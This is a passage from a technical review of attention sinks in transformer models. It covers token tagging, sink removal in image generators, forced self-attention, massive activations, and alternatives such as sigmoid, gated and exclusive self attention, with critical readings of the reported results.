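They then replaced the selected token's value with the corresponding one from another sequence. If a layer carries the message, the model should now produce the output that would be correct with the other sequence's message. In the second layer, the replacement reduced the error against that new target from 1.91 to 0.23, but in the first layer it reduced the error only to 1.87. The model needed both sinks, but only the second layer's carried the message in a form that this replacement could transfer.

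### Sinks that tag tokens

A sink later in the text can carry information about the text before it, unlike a sink at the first token. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that models use such sinks to label parts of a text, through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". The sink catches the attention of the tokens that follow it. The head then adds the sink's contribution to all of them as a shared tag, and a later layer uses the tag to find them again.

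To show how this could work, they build a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 5, separator, 2, 4, the correct answer is 3. Each number $x$ has the vector $(x, -1)$, where the second entry is reserved for the tag. The separator has the vector $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large.

In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The numbers after the separator score $s$ with it and far less with each other, so they attend almost entirely to the separator. The value matrix drops the first entry and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator contributes $(0, s)$. The last two numbers become approximately $(2, s-1)$ and $(4, s-1)$, while the 5 and the separator have tags of zero. The second layer then divides its attention almost equally between the two tokens with large tags and ignores the rest, which produces an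 average of 3.

The separator looks like an ordinary sink in the first layer, but a head that attends to it is very active. The separator contributes too much to count as a sink under the definition in the survey by Su and colleagues.

#### Evidence from Phi-3 Medium

Zhang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model. A head in layer 3 had two sinks in the same text, and its outputs fell into two groups according to which sink a token attended to. A similar grouping appeared in the residual stream at layer 17. This fits the account, but the residual stream keeps whatever a head writes unless another part of the model removes it. The grouping therefore shows that the tags may survive, but it doesn't show that any later layer uses them.

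Zhang and colleagues also compared methods for compressing the model by half. OATS preserves a low-rank part of each weight matrix, while Wanda and SparseGPT do not. Removing the low-rank part from one layer's attention matrices eliminated the sinks in the head they examined. The compressed models performed similarly on MMLU without worked examples, but the OATS model gained more as the number of examples rose to five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tags help the model keep the examples apart. However, compression changes many things besides sinks, so this comparison can't isolate the role of the tags.

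The abstract of an early version of the paper also overstates the theory. It claims that tasks like averaging require the mechanism, but the theorem only shows that one particular set of weights can solve the task with it.

#### Whether the accounts conflict

Zhang and colleagues think the idle-head account correctly describes the sink at the first token, but that tags explain sinks at later positions. Their main objection is that a head needs only one place to put unused attention, so the account does not explain why some texts have several sinks.

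Not every later sink is a tag, though. When Guo and colleagues gave OLMo-7B the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", a period became a sink along with the first token. Its value vector had shrunk during training like the first token's, as expected if heads use it to output little. A sink's position therefore doesn't reveal its function. Replacing its value vector, as Fesser and colleagues did in vision transformers, would be a better test.

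### Removing sinks from image generators

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. They have no causal mask, and their sinks can move from one step to the next. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) removed sinks from Stable Diffusion 3 while it generated images from 553 prompts. At every step, they blocked all attention to the token that received the most attention in each head. These tokens almost always belonged to the prompt rather than the image.

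Blocking the sink tokens in one or three layers did not measurably change how well the images matched the prompts or how highly a model of human preferences rated them. Blocking the top five tokens in one layer changed both scores by less than 1%.

The images themselves changed considerably, however. In a separate test, Wu and Summa blocked the same token in all heads of the middle layer and compared the result with blocking a random one:

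| Tokens blocked | Change in images with sinks blocked | Change with random tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 |

(The numbers are LPIPS distances, which measure how different two images look.)

Blocking one sink had more than six times the effect of blocking a random token. Blocking 10 or 50 sinks also lowered predicted human preference more than blocking as many random tokens did, though the match with the prompt remained stable.

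Wu and Summa conclude that sinks are not necessary for images to match the prompt. The evidence supports this, but blocking sinks still changes the images. It shifted them by 432 to 996 points on FID, another standard measure, compared with 115 for a new random seed and 331 for a different sampling schedule. Wu and Summa call the shift comparable to a drastic change of schedule, but it is larger than any of the ordinary variations they list.

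The sinks are also weaker than those in language models. In the middle layer, where they were strongest, the top token received about 10% of the attention, well below the 30% that Gu and colleagues require for a sink head. The top five tokens together received 31% to 42%, so blocking only the top token still left other strong sinks available. Blocking five tokens is a better test of whether sinks are necessary, but only in that layer.

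Wu and Summa point out that these results don't contradict Ran-Milo's proof, because generating an image may not involve anything like the trigger task. Sinks in video generators also seem dispensable. *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) reports that skipping the heads with sinks in the Mochi model had little effect on its videos. Some image generators instead produce an image one token at a time, as language models do with text. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) says it is unclear how far findings transfer between the two types of image generator.

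### Forcing a token to attend to itself

The experiments so far change existing sinks, but Kiya and colleagues tried to create one. The causal mask gives the first token diagonal attention in every head, whether or not the model has learned it. They tested whether this turns the first token into a sink.

They took 64-token passages without BOS and forced the token at position 16 to give itself all of its attention, in every head and layer. The other tokens could attend as usual. The table shows how many heads then had a sink at position 16:

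| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The forced weight explains little of the increase. It is one of the 49 weights averaged for position 16, so it adds about 2 percentage points to the average, while a head needs an average of 30% to count as having a sink there. The new sink did not replace the old one, as the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell by only 1 to 9 percentage points.

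The same change at positions 8 and 32 also created sinks in all five models, again most weakly in Mistral. Position encoding seems to matter much less. When Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the RoPE rotation of a random later position, the share of heads with a sink there changed by less than 3 percentage points in four models. In Mistral it rose from 3% to 15%.

Most of the effect comes from the early layers. Forcing self-attention only in layers 1 to 3 produced at least 90% as many sinks as forcing it in every layer, while forcing it only in middle or late layers had almost no effect. A token apparently becomes a sink because of changes to its vector in the early layers, and heads in later layers then attend to it.

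#### Unmixed values

Kiya and colleagues think the important factor is the result of a token attending only to itself, which they call value-non-mixing, rather than the self-attention itself. Such a token receives only its own value vector, while other tokens receive a mixture of several.

Repeating a token is one way to test this without changing the attention weights. In the sequence "home home home", all the value vectors are the same, so any average of them equals that same vector. In "home home cat home", the first two tokens still receive unmixed values, but "cat" and the token after it receive mixed ones. If the account is correct, only the tokens before "cat" should become sinks.

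This happened in both Llama models and Qwen2-7B, where between 42% and 80% of heads had a sink at the first token when one of the first three tokens was different. The figure was only 7% to 16% in Mistral and at most 0.6% in Pythia-1B. Pythia is the hardest case to explain, because forced self-attention had produced sinks in almost half of its heads. Repeated words are very unlike normal text, so this test may miss an effect that exists in ordinary passages. Unmixed values might also be only part of the explanation.

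Kiya and colleagues don't identify which heads or later steps turn an unmixed value into a sink. One possible explanation is that an early MLP learns to respond to the greater length of an unmixed value, since averaging different vectors usually produces a shorter one. They also don't establish whether sinks that occur naturally in the middle of a text arise in the same way.

### Massive activations

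The tokens that became sinks in these experiments also developed massive activations, which are a few extremely large numbers in a token's residual stream. These activations can make it harder to store a model's calculations with fewer bits. They may also explain how an arbitrary first word can become a sink.

Two tokens with the vectors (2, 1, −1) and (−1, 3, 2) have a cosine similarity of −0.11. If an early layer adds 100 to the first entry of both, they become (102, 1, −1) and (99, 3, 2), with a similarity of 0.999. Most current models rescale vectors to a standard length before each attention layer, so later heads receive almost the same vector from both tokens. A head can learn to give this vector a high score and a contribution near zero, and the same weights will do this for whichever token comes first.

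A large activation in the sink token may also let a head form a sink with smaller weights. Fesser and colleagues show that a head can make the sink's score high enough with either a large query-key matrix or a large activation in the sink token. In models that rescale the token vectors before computing attention scores, the large activation would help through the vector's direction rather than its length.

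Guo and colleagues found direct evidence that massive activations can produce sinks in a small model trained on the bigram-backcopy task. When they removed the output of the model's first attention layer and MLP, the vector of BOS was no longer unusually long. In the next attention layer, the attention scores for BOS and the length of its value vector also returned to normal. However, the test is not very selective, because it also removed everything else the first block had computed.

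Sinks and massive activations can also occur separately. The one-layer and two-layer models that Guo and colleagues trained formed sinks without unusually long vectors. In three-layer models, replacing the common training method Adam with plain gradient descent removed the long vectors but not the sinks. When Kiya and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B an input of one repeated token, every position developed massive activations but no head had a sink at the first token, presumably because that token no longer stood out from the others.

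The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear also varies between models. When Kiya and colleagues moved BOS to position 16, it developed massive activations in Llama 2 7B one layer before it became a sink, but in Mistral it became a sink first.

#### From diagonal attention to a sink

These results connect diagonal attention and attention sinks, which otherwise look like alternatives. A token with diagonal attention in all heads of the early layers can become a sink for the tokens after it. The first token always has diagonal attention because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself.

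Ordinary diagonal heads probably don't have this effect. Kiya and colleagues forced self-attention in every head at once, whereas a pretrained model usually has only a few diagonal heads, and the other heads in the layer still mix information from several tokens. But the experiment suggests a limit on how widely a model could use diagonal attention in its early layers. If all heads used it at a particular token, later tokens might attend to that token even when it held no relevant information. If all heads used it at every token, all the tokens might develop massive activations, and none would stand out as a sink.

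## Models trained with another way to ignore tokens

If heads form sinks because the softmax makes them put their attention somewhere, they should form fewer when they have another way to write nothing. Researchers have tested this by changing the attention formula and training models from scratch. In most of these language models, sinks at the first token shrink or disappear. It is harder to tell whether removing sinks improves a model, because these changes also affect how stably it trains and what its heads can compute.

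### Attention weights without a fixed total

Gu and colleagues made the most direct test. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}\, W_{VO}\,x_j$$

With sigmoid attention, three tokens that all score −10 get a weight of about 0.00005 each, so the head outputs almost nothing. As a control, Gu and colleagues also trained a model that divides the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.

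| Model | Attention | Weights sum to one | Sink heads | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | Softmax | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 60M | Sigmoid divided by its sum | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| 60M | Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| 1B | Softmax | Yes | 45.1% | 3.07 |
| 1B | Sigmoid | No | 2.5% | 3.10 |

(To count sinks in the models without a fixed total, the researchers divided the weights by their sum after training.)

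The sigmoid model had more sinks than the softmax model in the control that restored the fixed total, so the sigmoid itself does not prevent them. Another function without a fixed total gave a result similar to that of the sigmoid without one, with sinks in 0.8% of heads and a loss of 3.69. This fits Ran-Milo's proof that a ReLU head can solve the trigger task without a sink. The sigmoid models without a fixed total also developed no massive activations.

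The fixed total also limits the size of a head's output, however long the text is. If a thousand irrelevant tokens each get a sigmoid weight of 0.01, their combined weight is 10, whereas under softmax it can never exceed 1. Small differences in loss could therefore come from the scale of the outputs instead of the missing sinks. The differences were also inconsistent, since the sigmoid model was slightly better at 60 million parameters and slightly worse at a billion.

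### An extra term in the softmax denominator

A milder change keeps the softmax and adds one term to its denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces this to a 2023 proposal by Miller, who set the extra term to 1 ($b = 0$). The built-in sink in GPT-OSS is the same kind of term. It has no value vector, and each head learns its own $b$. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this lets a head ignore every token.

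With $b = 0$, three tokens that all score −10 get 0.014% of the attention in total, and three that all score 10 get more than 99.99%. An ordinary softmax gives each token a third of the attention in both cases.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* shows that the extra term is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary softmax output by a gate:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-L_i}}, \qquad L_i = \log \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}$$

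The gate is nearly closed when every score is far below $b$, and nearly open when at least one is far above it. A sink at BOS that contributes nothing works the same way. If BOS takes 90% of the attention, the head writes 10% of what it would write if all its attention went to the other tokens.

#### A ready-made sink

Gu and colleagues tested a similar design in their 60-million-parameter models. They gave each head an extra learned key, which queries can attend to like a token, and fixed its value at zero. This also adds a term to the denominator, but its size depends on the query. The sinks at the first token disappeared, and 73% of heads had a sink at the extra key instead. The loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the ordinary model.

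They then fixed the extra key's value at longer and longer vectors:

| Length of the extra value vector | Heads with a sink at the extra key | Heads with a sink at the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

When the extra key contributes a long vector, heads again attend to the first token, whose value vector can shrink during training. This is strong evidence that these heads use a sink to write little, not just because one position is easy to attend to.

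Only 18% of heads in the ordinary model had a sink at the first token, but 73% of heads used the ready-made sink. Many heads in the ordinary model must have been doing something else with their spare attention. They may have used diagonal attention, spread their attention widely or had weaker sinks that fell below the threshold.

#### Why BOS sinks survive in GPT-OSS

The smaller of the two GPT-OSS models (20.9 billion parameters; the larger has 116.8 billion) still has sinks at BOS. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* hypothesizes that heads still need BOS because the learned term has no value vector and so can't add a constant offset to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that the first token also receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, another model with a learned term.

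The missing value vector can't be the whole explanation, because the extra key of Gu and colleagues also had a value of zero, and it displaced the first-token sink entirely. Model size may explain the difference, as may $b$ being the same for every query in a head. To ignore all tokens for one query, a GPT-OSS head has to lower all of that query's scores below $b$, whereas it can use BOS as a sink by raising a single score. OpenAI's description of the architecture doesn't compare the model with one trained without this term, so we can't tell how many sinks the term removed.

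#### A comparison at three sizes

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* does provide such a comparison for smaller models, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows validation loss in bits per byte of text. The last column is for ordinary softmax models trained with an added penalty that discourages a layer from relying on a few heads while the others stay mostly idle.

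| Parameters | Ordinary softmax | Learned term | Output gate | Ordinary softmax with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.8152 | 0.8123 | 0.8176 | 0.8123 |
| 1B | 0.7591 | 0.7583 | 0.7572 | 0.7562 |
| 2B | 0.7243 | 0.7226 | 0.7232 | 0.7198 |

The learned term lowered the loss at every size, but never by more than 0.4%. The paper ranks output gates as the best of the three designs, but without the penalty, gates ranked last by loss at 0.6 billion parameters and second at 2 billion.

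As the last column shows, ordinary softmax with the penalty matched or beat both alternatives without it at every size. The penalty evens out how active the heads are but does not give them a new way to write nothing, so this result is some evidence against the idea that these designs help because they remove sinks.

Removing sinks does not make heads more active. The paper measures each head's activity by its average gate and finds many heads with very low activity in Llama 3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and the gated model Qwen3-Next. This would be expected if sinks are only one way to keep a head idle.

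### Gates on the output

An output gate makes the off switch explicit. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token's own vector:

$$o_i' = \sigma(W_\theta x_i) \odot o_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $o_i$ is the head's output before the final matrix that writes it to the residual stream. A gate can have one value for the whole head or one for each entry of its output. If the gate's values are close to zero, the head writes almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

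Gating greatly reduced attention sinks. The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average in the model without gates and 4.8% in the gated model. In layer 21, its share fell from 83% to 4%.

Gates do not always have this effect in released models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* found sinks that appear and disappear from layer to layer in the Qwen3.6 family, which *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* lists among the gated models.

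#### Why gated models predict better

Gates also improved predictions. Qiu and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, with 15 billion parameters in total and 2.54 billion active at a time. After 400 billion tokens, they compared perplexity, the exponential of the loss:

| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
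| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| 16 more query heads per layer | 201M | 5.953 |
| Output gate, one number per head | 1.6M | 5.792 |
| Output gate, one number per entry | 201M | 5.761 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 25M | 5.820 |
| Learned vector added to the output | 201M | 5.821 |

The extra parameters can't explain the improvement, because the gate with one number per head adds hardly any. The last two rows suggest that the off switch can't explain most of the improvement either.

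A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that receives attention, so it can't close a head for one query and leave it open for another that attends to the same token. The added vector doesn't scale the head's output. Each change still achieved more than three quarters of the best gate's improvement.

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. First, gates are often close to zero, which lets a head filter its output for each query. Second, a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices lets the head compute functions that no choice of $W_{VO}$ could produce, a benefit unrelated to ignoring tokens.

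Gates also make training more stable. For a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the maximum learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. In a longer run with larger batches, the ungated model failed to train at the higher rate, while the gated one reached a perplexity of 7.08.

A gated model differs from an ordinary one in at least three ways: it has an off switch, it can compute more functions, and it tolerates higher learning rates. The fall in first-token attention is good evidence that heads use sinks less when they have another off switch. But any of the three differences could have improved perplexity, so the improvement is not good evidence that sinks were making the ordinary model worse. Qiu and colleagues also report a gain of more than 10 points on RULER, a test of long texts, when they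 extended the models beyond their training length. The same three differences could have contributed to that gain.

### Gates and registers in vision transformers

A gate replaces only one of the things a sink can do. Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers on ImageNet photographs and counted suppressing sinks, which write almost nothing, and broadcasting sinks, which add a shared vector.

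They also gave some models a global pathway, which combines all the image patches into one vector and adds it to every token, so no single token has to broadcast that vector. During training, they penalized attention for adding the same vector to every token.

| Model | Suppressing sinks per image | Broadcasting sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
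| Output gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gates, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

Gates removed the suppressing sinks, but the total number of sinks increased more than eightfold. Accuracy still rose slightly. The model with the fewest sinks was the least accurate, so the number of sinks is a poor measure of a model's quality.

The evidence for a loss of suppressing sinks is weaker than the evidence for an increase in broadcasting sinks. The count covers 368 heads per image, so 0.25 sinks per image is already close to none. It also requires only 90% of queries to give the same token at least half of their attention. When Fesser and colleagues required this of every query, the ordinary model had just 0.02 suppressing sinks per image. Broadcasting sinks still increased, from 0.02 per image in the ordinary model to 1.56 in the gated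 one. However, each row of the table comes from a single training run, and the two models with the pathway also began training with a different scaling of each layer's output.

The increase may instead reflect how broadcasting sinks are counted. A sink counts as broadcasting if its value vector is at least half as long as the average for the other tokens, regardless of the gate. Once a head has a gate, training no longer needs to shrink the sink's value vector. The head could attend to a token with a long value vector, close its gate and write nothing, and the sink would still count as broadcasting. The effect of the penalty does not settle this, because Fesser and colleagues calculated it from the attention output before the gate. Measuring the output after the gate would show how many of these sinks really broadcast.

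Registers are extra learned tokens that take part in attention alongside the image patches and that the model discards at the end. In a version of DINOv2-G with four registers, the registers received most of the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches and the classification token. Both kinds of sink still occurred among the registers. Most register sinks had short value vectors, and a smaller group added a shared vector to the other tokens.

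Registers can still be useful. In a separate set of models, with three training runs per design, they raised the score on ADE20K, a test of labeling the regions of an image, from 0.166 to 0.187. ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 69.3%. Perhaps registers help by keeping sinks away from tokens that have to describe part of the image, even if the heads use sinks as much as before.

### Exclusive self attention

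*Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026) introduced a change that makes diagonal attention a better way to turn a head off, although Zhai's main aim was to make attention concentrate on context. The changes described above give heads an alternative to the sink but don't improve diagonal attention in this way.

Let $v_j$ be the value vector of token $j$ and $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ the usual weighted sum for token $i$. Exclusive self attention subtracts the part of $y_i$ that lies along the token's own value vector:

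$$z_i = y_i - \frac{y_i^\top v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}\, v_i$$

The result is always perpendicular to $v_i$. If a token gives itself all its attention (diagonal attention), $y_i$ equals $v_i$ and the result is zero.

The three-token example from the start shows the effect. Treat its contributions as value vectors, so that BOS has (0, 0.1), "the" has (4, 0) and "cat" has (0, 2). For "cat", the subtraction removes the second number:

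| Pattern | Weights for BOS, "the", "cat" | Ordinary output | Exclusive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | (1.33, 0.70) | (1.33, 0) |
| Attention sink | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 | (0.03, 0.11) | (0.03, 0) |
| Diagonal attention | 0.007, 0.007, 0.987 | (0.03, 1.97) | (0.03, 0) |

Diagonal attention used to add the longest vector to "cat". Now it works exactly as well as the sink, and only the small leak from "the" remains.

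The subtraction can also remove useful information. If "the" had the value (3, 3) and "cat" attended only to it, the output would be (3, 0) instead of (3, 3). *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) notes that the subtraction differs from scaling the output by $1 - a_{ii}$, because it also removes whatever other tokens contribute in the direction of $v_i$.

The proof by Súkeník and colleagues that only a sink can provide a hard switch does not apply to exclusive self attention. With the subtraction, the apostrophe in Gemma's apostrophe head could add a long vector to the next token and nothing to itself.

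#### Diagonal weights in the ordinary model

Zhai began by measuring attention in an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. For each layer, he averaged the attention weight from each token to itself over all heads and 1,024 texts. He describes these diagonal weights as relatively high but shows them only in a plot. He also found that a head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the token's own value vector, more so in later layers.

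"Relatively high" may still be a small share. A head that spread its attention evenly over texts of this length would give the current token only 0.4% on average. Oskin found that the current token received about 3% of all attention in Mistral-7B, also on texts of 2,048 tokens. This is about seven times the even share, but far less than a diagonal head would give it.

A token's attention output can resemble its own value vector even without diagonal attention. Zhai found that the value vectors in a text tend to point in similar directions, so an average over other tokens' values will also resemble the token's own. Exclusive self attention removes this shared direction along with the diagonal part.

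#### Results up to 2.7 billion parameters

Zhai trained ordinary and exclusive models of three sizes on about 100 billion tokens of web text. He chose the learning rates to suit the ordinary models. The exclusive models had lower training and validation losses at every size, which he again shows as curves. Their average accuracy on eight benchmarks was also higher:

| Parameters | Ordinary attention | Exclusive self attention | Difference |
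|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 53.22% | 53.48% | +0.26 |
| 1.3B | 56.16% | 57.19% | +1.03 |
| 2.7B | 58.06% | 59.42% | +1.36 |

The exclusive models did better in 20 of the 24 individual comparisons. At 1.3 billion parameters, their advantage in loss was nearly the same at four learning rates, so the choice of rate is unlikely to explain it. The advantage grew as Zhai lengthened the training texts from 512 to 16,384 tokens.

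The cost theorems had to assume that the update from diagonal attention is useful, and these results bear on that assumption. An exclusive head can't write a token's own value vector back to that token, so it can't add or delete information in that way. The models predicted text better without this ability, so either few heads need it or the MLPs can easily do the same work.

Zhai also compares the change to an attention sink, since a head can now send unwanted attention to the current token. To test this, he added learned sink tokens to both kinds of model at 1.3 billion parameters. The exclusive model kept its advantage in loss. If that advantage had come mainly from giving heads a new way to write nothing, the sink tokens should have given the ordinary model much of the same benefit. The exclusive model more likely does better for the reason Zhai had in mind, which is that its attention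 no longer duplicates information the residual stream already carries.

#### Whether sinks move to the diagonal

Zhai did not count sinks or diagonal heads in the exclusive models, and no one seems to have done so since. *Looped Diffusion Transformer* uses the method alongside output gates but does not measure where the attention goes. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition, adds it to a pretrained model. The loss became much worse at first, evidently because the pretrained model had relied on the part that the method removes, but it recovered quickly. The author says that no real ablation was done to compare the system with and without the change.

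Counting diagonal heads in exclusive models would be useful because two plausible arguments lead to opposite predictions. In these models, diagonal attention writes nothing from the first training step, whereas a sink at BOS works well only after training has shortened the value vector of BOS. This favors more diagonal heads. The other argument favors the sink, because diagonal attention needs larger query-key weights and no longer supplies an update that could make up for them. By that argument, exclusive models should have even fewer diagonal heads than ordinary ones.

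A fall in first-token sinks would still be hard to interpret, because the first token might stop being a sink for a reason unrelated to the new way of ignoring tokens. Kiya and colleagues found that a token tends to become a sink after it receives its own unmixed value vector in the early layers. Exclusive self attention removes this vector, and since the first token can attend only to itself, every head then writes zero to it in every layer. Training a model that applies the subtraction at every position except the first would separate the two explanations.
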